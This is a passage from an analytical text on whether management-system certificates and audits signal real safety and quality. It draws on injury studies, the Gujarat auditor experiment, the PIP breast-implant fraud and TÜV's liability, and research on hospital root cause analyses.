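Viswanathan and colleagues found that workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer injuries and illnesses than comparable ones. They estimate that certification then reduced the total number of cases by 20 per cent, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted work by 24 per cent.

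They separated the two effects by adding a second method, difference-in-differences, to matching. Here is how it works with invented numbers. Certified workplaces had 6 injuries per 100 workers before certification and 4 afterwards. Over the same years, uncertified workplaces went from 8 to 7. At the end the certified workplaces have 3 fewer injuries per 100 workers, but 2 of those 3 were there at the start. The estimated effect of certification is the difference between the two changes:

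(4 − 6) − (7 − 8) = −1

Without the certificate, the certified workplaces would presumably have improved by 1, as the others did, and ended at 5. They ended at 4 instead, which is 20 per cent lower. Comparing only the final figures, 4 and 7, would have given a benefit of 43 per cent.

The method removes differences that stay constant, such as a factory having always been careful, but not changes that happen at the same time as certification. If a new safety manager arrives, buys machine guards and applies for the certificate in the same year, any fall in injuries due to the guards is counted as an effect of certification. The injury figures are also somewhat uncertain because employers report them. An employer that takes the standard seriously may start recording injuries it used to miss, which would hide part of the benefit. One that wants to protect its certificate may discourage workers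 from reporting injuries, which would exaggerate the benefit.

In other countries, some researchers have found that accident rates did not fall further after certification to the same standard, and in Spain certificates were more common in industries with worse accident records. So certified firms are not always safer to begin with, and the 20 per cent figure may not hold outside the United States.

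Quality certification seems to have had less effect on injuries. In a sample of nearly 1,000 California companies, Levine and Toffel (2010), in *Quality Management and Job Quality*, matched companies that adopted ISO 9001 with others that did not. They estimated each company's propensity score, the probability that a company with its characteristics would adopt the standard, and compared adopters with non-adopters whose scores were similar. Only about 0.6 per cent of the companies in the data used to estimate these scores adopted the standard in a given year, so there were plenty of non-adopters to choose from. According to the online appendix, the characteristics included earlier injury costs, which makes it harder to argue that the adopters simply started out safer.

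The 2008 version of *Quality Management and Job Quality* reports that injury rates fell slightly at the adopters, but total injury costs did not. Growth may explain why. The adopters' sales, payroll and number of employees grew faster than those of the other companies, and more employees usually means more injuries in total, even if each worker is a little safer.

The adopters were also far less likely to go out of business. The standard may have helped them survive, or healthier companies may have chosen to adopt it for reasons the matching did not account for. The difference in survival also complicates the injury result, which covers only surviving companies. If the non-adopters that failed also had poor safety records, their absence would make the remaining non-adopters look safer and hide some of the adopters' advantage.

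The two injury studies used different samples and methods, so the gap between "20 per cent" and "slightly" is only suggestive. Still, one would expect such a gap if management systems mainly improve what their standards cover, because OHSAS 18001 was about injuries and ISO 9001 is about products and customers.

A buyer choosing between two suppliers can rely on both selection and effect, since it makes no difference to the buyer whether the safer supplier was always safe or became safe through certification. A government that makes certification compulsory can count only on the effect, because once every firm has to apply, applying is no longer a sign of a good firm.

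### Certificates without working systems

Certified workplaces could average a 20 per cent reduction in injuries even if half of them changed nothing, as long as the other half cut injuries by about 40 per cent. Researchers on organisations call it decoupling when a certified workplace changes nothing, and they use the same word for a related problem that is harder to see.

*From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) reviews the research on decoupling and criticises the usual understanding of it as a gap between policy and practice, where a firm adopts a rule but does not follow it. The laboratory at Jaloma that recorded samples nobody had taken is an extreme case of this gap. The paper adds a gap between means and ends, where the firm follows the rule but the rule does not bring about the intended result. For example, K.C. Pharmaceuticals could have retrained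 every operator exactly as planned, and the shorter ones would still have had to open the barrier to reach parts of the filling line.

The policy–practice gap is well documented among firms certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. According to Ferron Vilchez (2016), Aravind and Christmann (2011) found that some certified firms had put little time or money into maintaining and updating their environmental management systems, and that these firms' environmental performance did not differ significantly from that of uncertified firms. Facilities that implemented the standard well did perform better than uncertified ones, but the difference was no longer significant when Aravind and Christmann took all the certified facilities together.

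Both groups of facilities held the same certificate, so a customer could not tell from it which group a supplier belonged to. Ferron Vilchez concludes that managers can adopt a standard, not adopt it, or adopt it only symbolically.

Customers have some influence over that choice. Christmann and Taylor (2005), in *Firm Self-Regulation Through International Certifiable Standards*, found that ISO-certified firms in China decided how far to comply based on their customers' preferences, how closely those customers monitored them and what penalties they expected. The firms' capabilities also mattered, so poor compliance was not always a cynical choice. Their findings suggest that a customer who relies on the certificate alone gets less from the same supplier than one who keeps checking. FDA reported a similar pattern at K.C. Pharmaceuticals, which investigated complaints according to which client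 was involved.

An audit has a fair chance of catching a policy–practice gap, because the auditor can go to the shop floor and see whether people follow the procedure. It is much less suited to catching a means–ends gap, because the auditor checks whether the system conforms to the standard, and a system can conform in every respect while the fault continues. Research has had a similar limitation. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024), a paper on corporate social responsibility, argues that scholars need to move on from studying whether companies carry out such activities to studying what the activities do for society and the environment.

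Liu describes such a case in hospital software. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff when a patient was developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. When outside researchers tested it at an academic medical centre, it missed 67 per cent of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts on 18 per cent of all patients in the hospital. It scored 0.63 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Earlier reports had put the score at 0.76 to 0.83.

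Yet Liu notes that the failure to validate the model locally was not a nonconformity on the manufacturer's part. A corrective action system responds when something fails to meet a requirement, and no requirement on the manufacturer covered this problem. An auditor reading the manufacturer's files would therefore have had no nonconformity to report. The manufacturer did later replace the model, but nothing in the system guaranteed that it would.

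### How much a certificate adds

We can use all this to roughly estimate a certificate's value. The numbers in this part are invented because nobody has measured the real ones.

Take 1,000 firms, of which 500 have a working system for finding and removing the causes of failures. The other 500 have the documents but not the practice. Before seeing any certificate, an outsider should give a firm a 50 per cent chance of having a working system. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the firms with a working system get certified, and 60 per cent of the firms without one. That makes 450 certified firms with working systems and 300 without, so the chance that a certified firm has a working system is

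450 / (450 + 300) = 60 per cent

The certificate raises the estimate by only ten points, from 50% to 60%, because its effect depends on the ratio between the two certification rates, here 0.9 / 0.6 = 1.5. The odds that a firm's system worked were 1 to 1 before, and the certificate multiplies them by this ratio to give 1.5 to 1. If the two rates were equal, the ratio would be 1 and the certificate would not change the estimate, however rigorous the audit looked.

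In this example, the absence of a certificate is more informative than its presence. Only 50 of the 250 uncertified firms, or 20 per cent, have working systems. A buyer could sensibly be suspicious of a firm without a certificate but only mildly reassured by a firm with one.

The mix of firms that certify changes as a standard spreads. In its early years, few firms without a working system bother to certify. Later, customers start to require certification, consultants sell ready-made documentation, and the firms that held out have to certify too. The table follows the same 1,000 firms through four invented stages.

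| Stage | Working systems certified | Non-working systems certified | All firms certified | Chance the system works, if certified | Chance the system works, if uncertified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20% | 5% | 12.5% | 80% | 46% |
| Middle | 60% | 30% | 45% | 67% | 36% |
| Late | 90% | 60% | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| Near-universal | 99% | 95% | 97% | 51% | 17% |

By the last stage the ratio is 0.99 / 0.95, or about 1.04, and a certificate raises the chance that a firm has a working system by one percentage point. Whatever numbers are chosen, the chance that a certified firm has a working system cannot exceed *p* / *c*, where *p* is the share of firms with working systems and *c* is the share of all firms that hold a certificate. With *p* at 50 per cent and *c* at 97 per cent, that ceiling is 51.5 per cent, even if every firm with a working system is certified.

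Certification could also become near-universal because nearly all firms had built working systems. Then *p* would be high, and a buyer could trust most firms with or without a certificate. The certificate would still not help the buyer pick out the bad ones.

Gray and colleagues found a smaller advantage among late adopters, which fits this pattern, though they measured compliance at the plants and not how often good and bad plants were certified. The injury research is more favourable to certificates. If certification itself improves some firms, *p* rises as the standard spreads, and the table is too pessimistic because it holds *p* at 50 per cent.

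A customer who wants to be more than 60 per cent sure that a certified firm's system works needs evidence beyond the certificate. For example, the customer might ask for the audit report and find that the auditor tested whether the fixes for three old failures had held. If 80 per cent of certified firms with working systems could produce such a report, and 20 per cent of those without working systems could, the likelihood ratio is 4. The report then raises the odds that the system works from 1.5 to 6, and the probability from 60 to about 86 per cent. A customer considering an AI company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate could do the same calculation, but would have the same difficulty finding reliable values for the two rates.

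### What FDA does with an ISO 13485 certificate

FDA does not accept an ISO 13485 certificate in place of an inspection, even though its 2026 device rule adopted the standard. Some commenters argued that certified firms should be able to use the certificate to demonstrate compliance, since the rule was meant to align American requirements with other countries'. FDA also refused this, and it will not require certificates, issue them or rely on them in overseeing manufacturers.

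Part 806 of FDA's device regulations covers reports to the agency when a firm corrects or removes a product already on the market. FDA said it could not be sure that independent ISO 13485 audits check compliance with this part. A certified firm might therefore have good records of a recall that it never reported to FDA.

In its economic analysis of the rule, FDA expected 25,294 establishments to have to learn the new requirements and assumed that 5,352 of them did not yet comply with ISO 13485, which leaves about 79 per cent that did. This figure is rough, because the agency had no robust data and counted very small American manufacturers as the ones that did not comply. Complying with the standard is also not the same as holding a certificate. But if 79 per cent of device makers were certified and half of all device makers had working corrective action systems, at most 63 per cent of the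 certified makers could have had working systems.

Commenters also suggested a more modest use for certification, asking FDA to count it among the risk factors when it designed its new approach to inspections. The agency made no commitment and replied that it would decide later which details of its approach to share. A certificate could help somewhat in deciding which firms to visit first, even if it is too weak to replace a visit. In the "late" row of the table, 40 per cent of certified firms lack a working system, which is far too many to leave uninspected. The figure for uncertified firms is 80 per cent, so an agency with too few investigators would find more problems by visiting those first.

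FDA chose instead to look at more of the evidence directly. Its investigators may now read a device maker's internal audits, supplier audits and management reviews. FDA reasons that this adds little burden because firms already have to show these records to other regulators. An internal audit that lists the same unrepaired fault three years in a row is far better evidence about corrective action than a certificate, provided that staff still write candidly when they know the regulator may read it.

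FDA oversees the auditors in the Medical Device Single Audit Program, but not those behind ordinary certificates. The value of an ordinary certificate depends on how often auditors pass firms that have only the paperwork. In the invented example, auditors passed 60 per cent of such firms. The real figure depends partly on who chooses the auditor and who pays.

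## Auditor incentives in a field experiment and the PIP breast implant case

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) measured how often auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat passed a failing plant when the plant chose and paid them. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, they compared auditors' pollution readings with readings that independent engineers took at the same plants soon afterwards. For about half of the plants, they also changed who picked the auditor, who paid and who checked the work. These audits covered smoke and waste water instead of quality systems, but an advantage of studying pollution is that someone else can measure it again.

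### The audit market in Gujarat

Since 1996, a court order has required many of Gujarat's more polluting plants to submit an environmental audit every year. An auditor visits three times, takes air and water samples, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. As safeguards, the court required audit teams to have specified science degrees and renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, and allowed the board to strike off auditors who file false reports.

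But the plants still hired the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 rupees. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the required samples. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report to the experiment's funder, adds that many of the auditors with the best reputations had cut back or closed their audit business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

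### What the rechecks found

The experiment covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010, of which 240 stayed in the existing system. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the rechecks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

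Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants in the existing system. The auditors of these plants did not know this might happen. They had reported 7 per cent of the plants as over the legal limit for soot and dust from boilers, but the colleges found 59 per cent over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, compared with 19 per cent of the rechecks. The auditors also reported fewer very low readings than the engineers found. An auditor who only wanted to make the client look good would have no reason to hide a very low reading, so it seems that many wrote down a passing number without measuring anything.

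The table covers all the pollutants. The first two rows follow from the estimates by Duflo and colleagues. The last two rest on the assumption that auditors never reported a reading as over the limit when it was truly within it.

| | Plant chose and paid the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to rechecks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
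| Over-limit readings that auditors passed | 65% | 14% |
| Chance that a passed reading was truly within the limit | 66% | 92% |

Under the existing system, a pass from an auditor raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56 to 66 per cent. The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both systems at once, and these firms reported more pollution at the plants the researchers had assigned to them than at plants in the other system. The reform therefore did not simply attract more honest auditors. The auditors are also unlikely to have lacked the skill to measure correctly.

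### How the plants responded

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed system, and most of the reduction was in water pollution. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research network with which all four researchers are affiliated, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. The 0.21 estimate depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants in the existing system, and it falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings.

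The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The dirtiest plants had cut their pollution, but mostly not enough to comply. Plants apparently reduced pollution only until they no longer expected severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70 per cent where pollution was over ten times the limit.

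The researchers found no significant increase in spending on pollution control, although their cost data were poor. They had heard that many plants already owned treatment equipment and left it switched off to save money. If so, much of the improvement may have come from plants turning the equipment on. Honest audits would then have led plants to fix a problem they already knew about, which is easier than getting a firm to find a cause it does not understand.

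### Which part of the reform mattered

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and rechecks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Rechecks do little if plants can still hire the most lenient auditor, auditors can keep a higher fee without spending it on the audit, and random assignment fails if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work.

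The accuracy bonus began a year later, so there is some separate evidence of its effect. Reported pollution in the reformed group had been falling, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus started, with no similar jump in the other group. However, the researchers had also just shown each auditor how accurate their first-year readings were, and learning that someone really had been checking may have had its own effect. Rechecks also seem to have mattered, since auditors became more accurate in the existing system after a recheck at one of their other clients. There is no such separate evidence for random assignment and central payment, the two changes that dealt most directly with the conflict of interest.

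The researchers also randomly assigned some plants to more frequent government inspections. Duflo and colleagues report in a preliminary analysis that inspections rose from 1.4 to 3.1 a year and citations more than doubled, but costly penalties hardly increased. Pollution fell by about 0.10 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The estimate is too imprecise to show that better audits work better than more inspections, because its margin of error includes an effect as large as that of the audit reform. But the results suggest that finding more violations achieves little if costly penalties don't follow.

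Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state in 2015. Software assigns the auditors, so neither the regulator nor the plant can choose one, and plants pay a fixed fee. In August 2025, India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also require random assignment. The rules leave fees to later guidelines, and one clause still mentions audits that a project's owner assigns. Random assignment with low fees and few rechecks would differ a good deal from the system in the experiment and might not work as well.

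J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India* says it is reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets if the reforms are adapted to them. The recheck would be the hardest part to adapt to management-system certification. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, but there is no equivalent measurement of whether "the firm takes effective corrective action". The closest substitute might be to pick some of the fixes an auditor accepted last year and send someone else to check whether the faults have come back.

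### Thirteen audits at PIP

The auditors in the Gujarat study were small private firms. Duflo and colleagues speculated that large institutions have less reason to distort their results because they have more of a reputation to protect. TÜV Rheinland, a large German testing and certification company, had such a reputation when it audited Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

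Under EU law, PIP needed a notified body, a company authorised to assess medical devices, to approve its quality system before it could sell its implants with the CE mark. It appointed TÜV. According to *Prothèses PIP*, a report in the French doctors' newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, TÜV carried out 13 checks on PIP's premises between October 1997 and January 2010 and never recorded a breach. For the last seven of those years, PIP was filling implants with an unapproved silicone gel.

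PIP hid its own gel during the yearly audits, as justice.fr (2021) explains in a summary of a ruling by the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence. But it did not hide its purchases of approved gel, which came from a single authorised supplier and were too small for the number of implants it made. According to the Cour de cassation (2023), France's highest civil court, the auditors had access to accounts that showed this, and in 2004 PIP had bought no approved gel at all. Anyone who multiplied the number of implants by the weight of gel in each and compared the result with the purchases would have seen the discrepancy.

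In 2010, a check by the French medicines agency uncovered the fraud, which the private auditor had missed. About 30,000 women in France and 300,000 worldwide had the implants, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*, and the agency had recorded more than 7,500 ruptures. A court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison in December 2013, and he appealed.

### What the courts required of the auditor

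Elisabeth Schmitt, who had received PIP implants in Germany in 2008, sued TÜV for €40,000. She argued that checking PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what EU law required, and its *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) held that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine the devices or read the manufacturer's business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations. The court added that notified bodies' role is to protect the people who use the devices, but that national law governs when patients can claim damages.

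This could reward an auditor for not looking. An auditor who has to read the purchase records only once there is evidence of a problem may never have to read them if the evidence is in those records.

French courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV was liable. In November 2013, the commercial court in Toulon held it liable and ordered it to pay a provisional €3,000 to each of 1,700 women. A court in Paris cleared the company, and so did the appeal court in Aix in July 2015. The Cour de cassation overturned the Aix ruling in 2018 and sent the case to the Cour d'appel de Paris (2021), which held TÜV partly liable in May 2021 but rejected many of the claims. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*, TÜV's lawyer said the decision contradicted both the EU judgment and a January 2021 ruling by the appeal court in Versailles. By then the appeal court in Aix had also ruled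 against TÜV in a separate case.

In May 2023, the Cour de cassation largely settled TÜV's liability. It counted the records TÜV's auditors had access to as evidence, whether or not they had looked at them. The low gel purchases suggested that the implants did not comply, which justified an unannounced visit. The remaining dispute was about dates, which determine which women and distributors can claim. The court rejected one appeal ruling that had started TÜV's duty to make such visits only in September 2006, because the purchases had been too low before then. In a companion ruling, the Cour de cassation (2023) faulted another appeal court for holding TÜV responsible from April 2001, even though the fraud began only in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004.

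Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses* reported the outcome as final confirmation of TÜV's liability. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two more similar rulings from 2024. The threat of such damages gives certifiers a reason to look harder, but it acts slowly. The ruling came thirteen years after the fraud was discovered, whereas auditors in Gujarat could lose their bonus within a year.

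### What EU device law changed

Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the 2017 judgment left the industry unsure whether it still needed unannounced visits. The European Commission had recommended them at least once every three years in a nonbinding 2013 recommendation. Seven weeks after the judgment, the EU adopted a new Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021. As adopted, it requires notified bodies to audit a manufacturer without warning at least once every five years and to test a sample of its products. For the highest-risk devices, which include breast implants, auditors must also check, where appropriate, that the quantities of essential materials match the number of finished devices, a comparison that would have exposed PIP.

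Testing product samples works well against this kind of fraud because it affects so many units. If half of a firm's implants contain the wrong gel, the chance that five taken at random all contain the right one is about 3 per cent. A sample of five would rarely reveal a fault that affects one implant in a thousand. Unannounced visits make it harder to hide the gel, but only one is required every five years, so a fraud that starts just after a visit could still run for years.

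The European regulation changed what auditors must examine, but it still lets the manufacturer choose and pay its notified body. The Gujarat experiment changed who appoints the auditors. Each reform could fail where the other would help. A randomly assigned auditor would probably still have missed PIP's fraud if they had announced every visit and never compared the gel purchases with the implants. An auditor who wants to keep a client can make an unannounced visit and still not look very hard.

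The French courts faulted TÜV for a lack of care, not for selling a favourable report, and the case does not show whether PIP's fees influenced TÜV's auditors.

### The certifiers' defence

Certifiers commonly reply that a management-system audit is not designed to detect fraud, and that they never promised it would. This is partly true, because an auditor spends a few days a year at a plant and depends largely on what the staff show them. A determined firm can deceive even a regulator for years, as Ranbaxy did with its false test data. Certification would also cost much more if every audit had to rule out fraud.

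But the defence does not apply well to PIP. The purchase records were genuine and open to the auditors, and checking that a firm makes its product from the approved material is an ordinary part of a quality audit. Even without suspecting a crime, TÜV had reason to ask how PIP had made implants in 2004 without buying any approved gel. A supplier mix-up or a bookkeeping error would have produced the same mismatch, and an auditor should want to know about those too.

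Certifiers can point to published limits on what a certificate means. For example, ISO and the accreditors' forum state that certification does not guarantee that every product will conform. A purchasing manager might know of this statement, but a patient probably would not, and would see a CE mark at most. The EU court also takes the view that notified bodies exist to protect patients, which makes it hard to treat the certificate as a private matter between the auditor and the manufacturer.

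Several distributors sued TÜV alongside the patients, which suggests that professional buyers had also relied on its audits. The lawsuits are weak evidence of what the distributors believed beforehand, because they sued with hindsight and had few other parties to recover money from. PIP was insolvent, and its insurance was capped at €3 million, or about €460 per victim, according to *Responsabilité de l'Etat et dispositifs médicaux*, a French legal study.

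Gujarat's pollution board considered the audits unreliable and reviewed them mostly as a formality, so few people there were misled, but the audits were also of little use. Certifiers who rely on disclaimers in the small print face the same problem, because a buyer who fully accepts the disclaimer has little reason to pay more for a certified supplier.

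## Studies of hospital root cause analyses

PIP hid its silicone gel from the auditors, and many auditors in Gujarat seem to have written down readings they never took. Hospital investigations are a better test of whether corrective action fails even when nobody is lying. After a serious accident, most American hospitals carry out a root cause analysis (RCA), in which a small team reconstructs what happened, looks for contributing factors and recommends changes. Since 1997, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has required an RCA after the most serious accidents.

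Researchers have graded hundreds of root cause analyses from hospitals. Unlike the investigations in FDA's warning letters, these were not selected because a regulator found them inadequate, and some studies cover nearly every serious accident in a region over several years. Hospital staff may still withhold information to protect themselves or a colleague, but the studies describe nothing like Ranbaxy's false test data.

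### One wrong lens and two kinds of remedy

*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) describes a routine cataract operation in which a patient received the wrong artificial lens. Staff soon noticed, took the patient back to the operating room and safely redid the procedure. The investigators found that two lenses had been in the room, the right one from the surgeon and the wrong one from an assistant, and that the double check had failed. The hospital planned a new protocol stressing the surgeon's responsibility for choosing the lens, a training programme, better documentation and a poster about double checks. A year later, a different surgeon at the same hospital picked the wrong lens and implanted it in another patient.

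All four measures depend on people remembering to do the right thing. A stronger remedy would make the mistake hard to commit. For example, the hospital could keep its lenses in a locked cabinet that releases only the one whose barcode matches the patient's order. The cabinet would still release the wrong lens if someone had entered the wrong order. Surgeons would also need a way to override it when an operation goes badly, and the remedy would be weak again if they got used to overriding it.

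The National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA2: Improving Root Cause Analyses and Actions to Prevent Harm* (2015) ranks remedies by how much they rely on people's memory and attention. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals for veterans, developed this ranking in 2001 from one that other industries had long used to protect workers.

| Strength | Kinds of action | Example |
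|---|---|---|
| Stronger | New equipment or building changes, designs that force the correct step, simpler processes | Tubing that physically cannot connect to the wrong device |
| Intermediate | Checklists, software alerts, more staff, fewer distractions, simulation training | A quiet room for programming medication pumps |
| Weaker | Double checks, warnings, new policies, ordinary training | Showing staff how to use a machine that is hard to use |

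The ranking is a sensible judgement about types of action, but it does not measure what each one achieved. It also places "tangible involvement by leadership" in the strongest group, although this too depends on people remembering to do it.

### What hospital investigators recommend

Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined 302 root cause analyses from a large teaching hospital in New York State between 2001 and 2008. In 196 of them, the team proposed no changes because it judged that the care had met the accepted standard. The other 106 contained 499 proposed solutions. Training made up 20 per cent of these and reminders of existing policy another 15 per cent. Together with policy changes and staff counselling, they accounted for about half. Only 9 per cent of the solutions were changes to the physical environment or the computer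 systems.

In one case, surgeons had left a sponge inside a patient. The investigators wrote, "Analysis confirmed that our counting policy is effective as written despite this occurrence". They blamed human error and recommended re-emphasising the policy at staff meetings. But a counting policy is not very effective if it fails whenever someone miscounts. In those eight years, the hospital investigated 25 cases of objects left inside patients and nine operations or procedures at the wrong site.

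Other hospitals have similar results. In *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable?* (2018), Hibbert, Thomas and colleagues graded every recommendation from 227 RCAs of serious accidents in the public health system of Victoria, Australia, between 2010 and 2015. They rated 8 per cent of the 1,137 recommendations strong, 44 per cent medium and 48 per cent weak. Seventy-two per cent of the RCAs contained no strong recommendations.

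A newer study, *Do patient safety incident investigations align with systems thinking?* (Bowditch, Molloy and colleagues, 2025), covers 300 investigations from 2022 and 2023 in three Australian states, including Victoria. It rated 6 per cent of the recommendations strong, 51 per cent medium and 43 per cent weak. Hibbert co-wrote both studies, so they are not independent. The small differences between their results don't show a trend, because the states and the counting rules differ.

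The results also depend heavily on where the line between medium and weak actions is drawn. Bowditch and colleagues counted reviewing or improving an existing policy as medium, while the National Patient Safety Foundation lists new policies among the weaker actions. If all the policy reviews were graded weak, the weak share would rise from 43 to about 62 per cent. The strong share would stay at 6 per cent, so it is the more reliable figure.

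Almost all the Australian investigators said they had taken a systems approach, which means looking beyond individuals to equipment, workload and organisation. Yet nearly half of the contributing factors they named concerned people, such as a clinician's decision or communication within a team. In 32 investigations, they named no other kind of factor. The investigators were probably sincere, but they relied largely on interviews and documents, which show what people did more readily than why the work was hard to do correctly.

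### Whether the remedies worked

None of these grades measures whether a recommendation worked. Kwok, Mah and Pang (2020), in *Our first review*, set out to evaluate how effective RCA recommendations were at 43 public hospitals and institutes in Hong Kong, and they too graded them strong, medium or weak. *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, a review of eleven studies of hospital investigations, found that none had comprehensive data on recurrence. In one of the eleven, local managers judged that 84 per cent of 277 completed actions had made things better or much better. That is the most favourable figure available, but the managers were rating changes in their own hospitals.

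Some recommendations fail because nobody carries them out. Peerally and colleagues cite estimates that hospitals implement between 45 and 70 per cent of them.

The 25 retained objects in New York are hard to interpret because such cases were rare. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year and had roughly one case in 11,000 operations, or three a year. Suppose cases occur independently. If a new remedy halves the rate to 1.5 a year, there is still a 19 per cent chance of three or more cases in the following year, and the remedy would look useless. If it does nothing, there is a 20 per cent chance of one case or none, and it would look like a success. Kellogg and colleagues also lacked the detail to examine each solution in context. The hospital did not eliminate the problem, but the count can't show how many cases there would have been without the RCAs.

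The evidence is better for one kind of event, suicides on mental health wards in VA hospitals, where staff began using a checklist to find physical hazards. *Sustained Effectiveness of the Mental Health Environment of Care Checklist* reports that the suicide rate fell from 4.2 per 100,000 admissions before the checklist to 0.74 afterwards, and that the effect did not fade. These rates reflect 24 deaths before the checklist and five after, between 2000 and 2015, according to VA Research Currents.

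The death rate fell by 82 per cent per admission but 75 per cent per day of care, because the average stay also shortened, from about 15 days to 11 as implied by the two sets of rates. Other hospitals were improving too. Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World* reports that an earlier study, from 2012, found a 62 per cent reduction at VA hospitals and an estimated 21 per cent elsewhere. If deaths at VA hospitals would have fallen by 21 per cent without the checklist, the checklist roughly halved the remaining deaths. That is a large effect, but it rests on small numbers and a before-and-after comparison.

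The VA ranks a checklist as an intermediate action, but removing the hazards it finds as a strong one. The result is therefore better evidence for strong actions than for RCA, because a hospital can search its wards for hazards without investigating a death. RCA may still have helped. The VA's patient safety centre had made analysing inpatient suicides one of its first projects, which let it study deaths from many hospitals together. A single hospital may have too few suicides to notice what they have in common.

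### The objection to a single root cause

Peerally and colleagues object to the name "root cause analysis" because it implies that an accident has one cause, or very few. Some common techniques encourage investigators to think this way. In the "five whys", investigators ask why the accident happened, then why that cause arose, and so on. This produces a single chain of events and can leave out other events that contributed.

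In the first lens accident, asking why the wrong lens was in the room leads to the assistant who brought it. A rule that only surgeons may bring lenses would have prevented that accident, but not the next one, in which the surgeon chose the wrong lens. Suppose wrong lenses reach patients by three separate routes, each responsible for one accident in 30,000 operations. A hospital that closes one route completely removes a real root cause, but it will still have two accidents in 30,000 operations from the other routes.

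Investigators also choose where to stop. Peerally and colleagues write that a team may end its analysis at "a cause of mutual convenience", leaving out causes that the hospital feels unable to change. For instance, a supplier may be responsible for a badly designed device, and hospitals have little power over their suppliers. The team can instead recommend training staff to use the device more carefully.

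*The process and perspective of serious incident investigations*, a review of research on mental health services, reports that investigators there rarely find root causes. It also cites work arguing that RCA is ill-suited to rare and complex events such as suicide. The VA's results suggest that preventing suicides does not always require a full explanation. Its hospitals reduced deaths by making the wards safer, without having to establish why each patient had become suicidal.

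Critics and defenders of RCA disagree mostly about how well it is practised. The National Patient Safety Foundation, which defends RCA, agrees that the name wrongly implies one cause, while Peerally and colleagues, who criticise it, consider it promising and want better-trained investigators. The practice does give reason for concern. In half of the Australian investigations, the team identified two contributing factors or fewer, and in 23 per cent it identified none. Bowditch and colleagues contrast this with recent aviation research, in which experts in how people and equipment work together found 15 or 16 per incident. A long list may be full of trivial factors, but a team that identifies none has no basis for a remedy.

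### Requiring stronger remedies

The National Patient Safety Foundation proposes judging an investigation by what the hospital does afterwards. It calls its version of root cause analysis RCA2, or "RCA squared", and the second A stands for action. Each review should produce at least one intermediate or stronger action. One named person, not a committee, is responsible for each action and has a deadline. The chief executive or another senior manager approves or rejects each recommendation and explains any rejection to the team in writing.

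Under RCA2, human error is not an acceptable root cause. If a competent, well-meaning nurse makes a mistake under normal working conditions, another nurse can make it too. Retraining the first nurse may make her less likely to repeat it, but it doesn't help her colleagues avoid it. The foundation also rules out using the findings to punish staff, because they might stop cooperating. A separate process handles blameworthy conduct.

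Every action also needs a measure. In the foundation's example, a hospital trying out new technology to get staff to clean their hands might watch 100 encounters between staff and patients over seven days and expect staff to comply in 95 per cent of them. This is a process measure, which shows whether staff are doing what the hospital planned. An outcome measure would be a 20 per cent fall in infections spread by contact with staff.

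The foundation recommends a mix of the two but requires only one measure per action, which can be just a record that the hospital carried out the action. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions* set the same minimum. A hospital could therefore satisfy both by documenting its training sessions, much as a drug plant can close a CAPA file after a document review. The rule on strength is also easy to meet, since about three-quarters of the Australian investigations already included at least one medium or strong recommendation by Bowditch and colleagues' grading.

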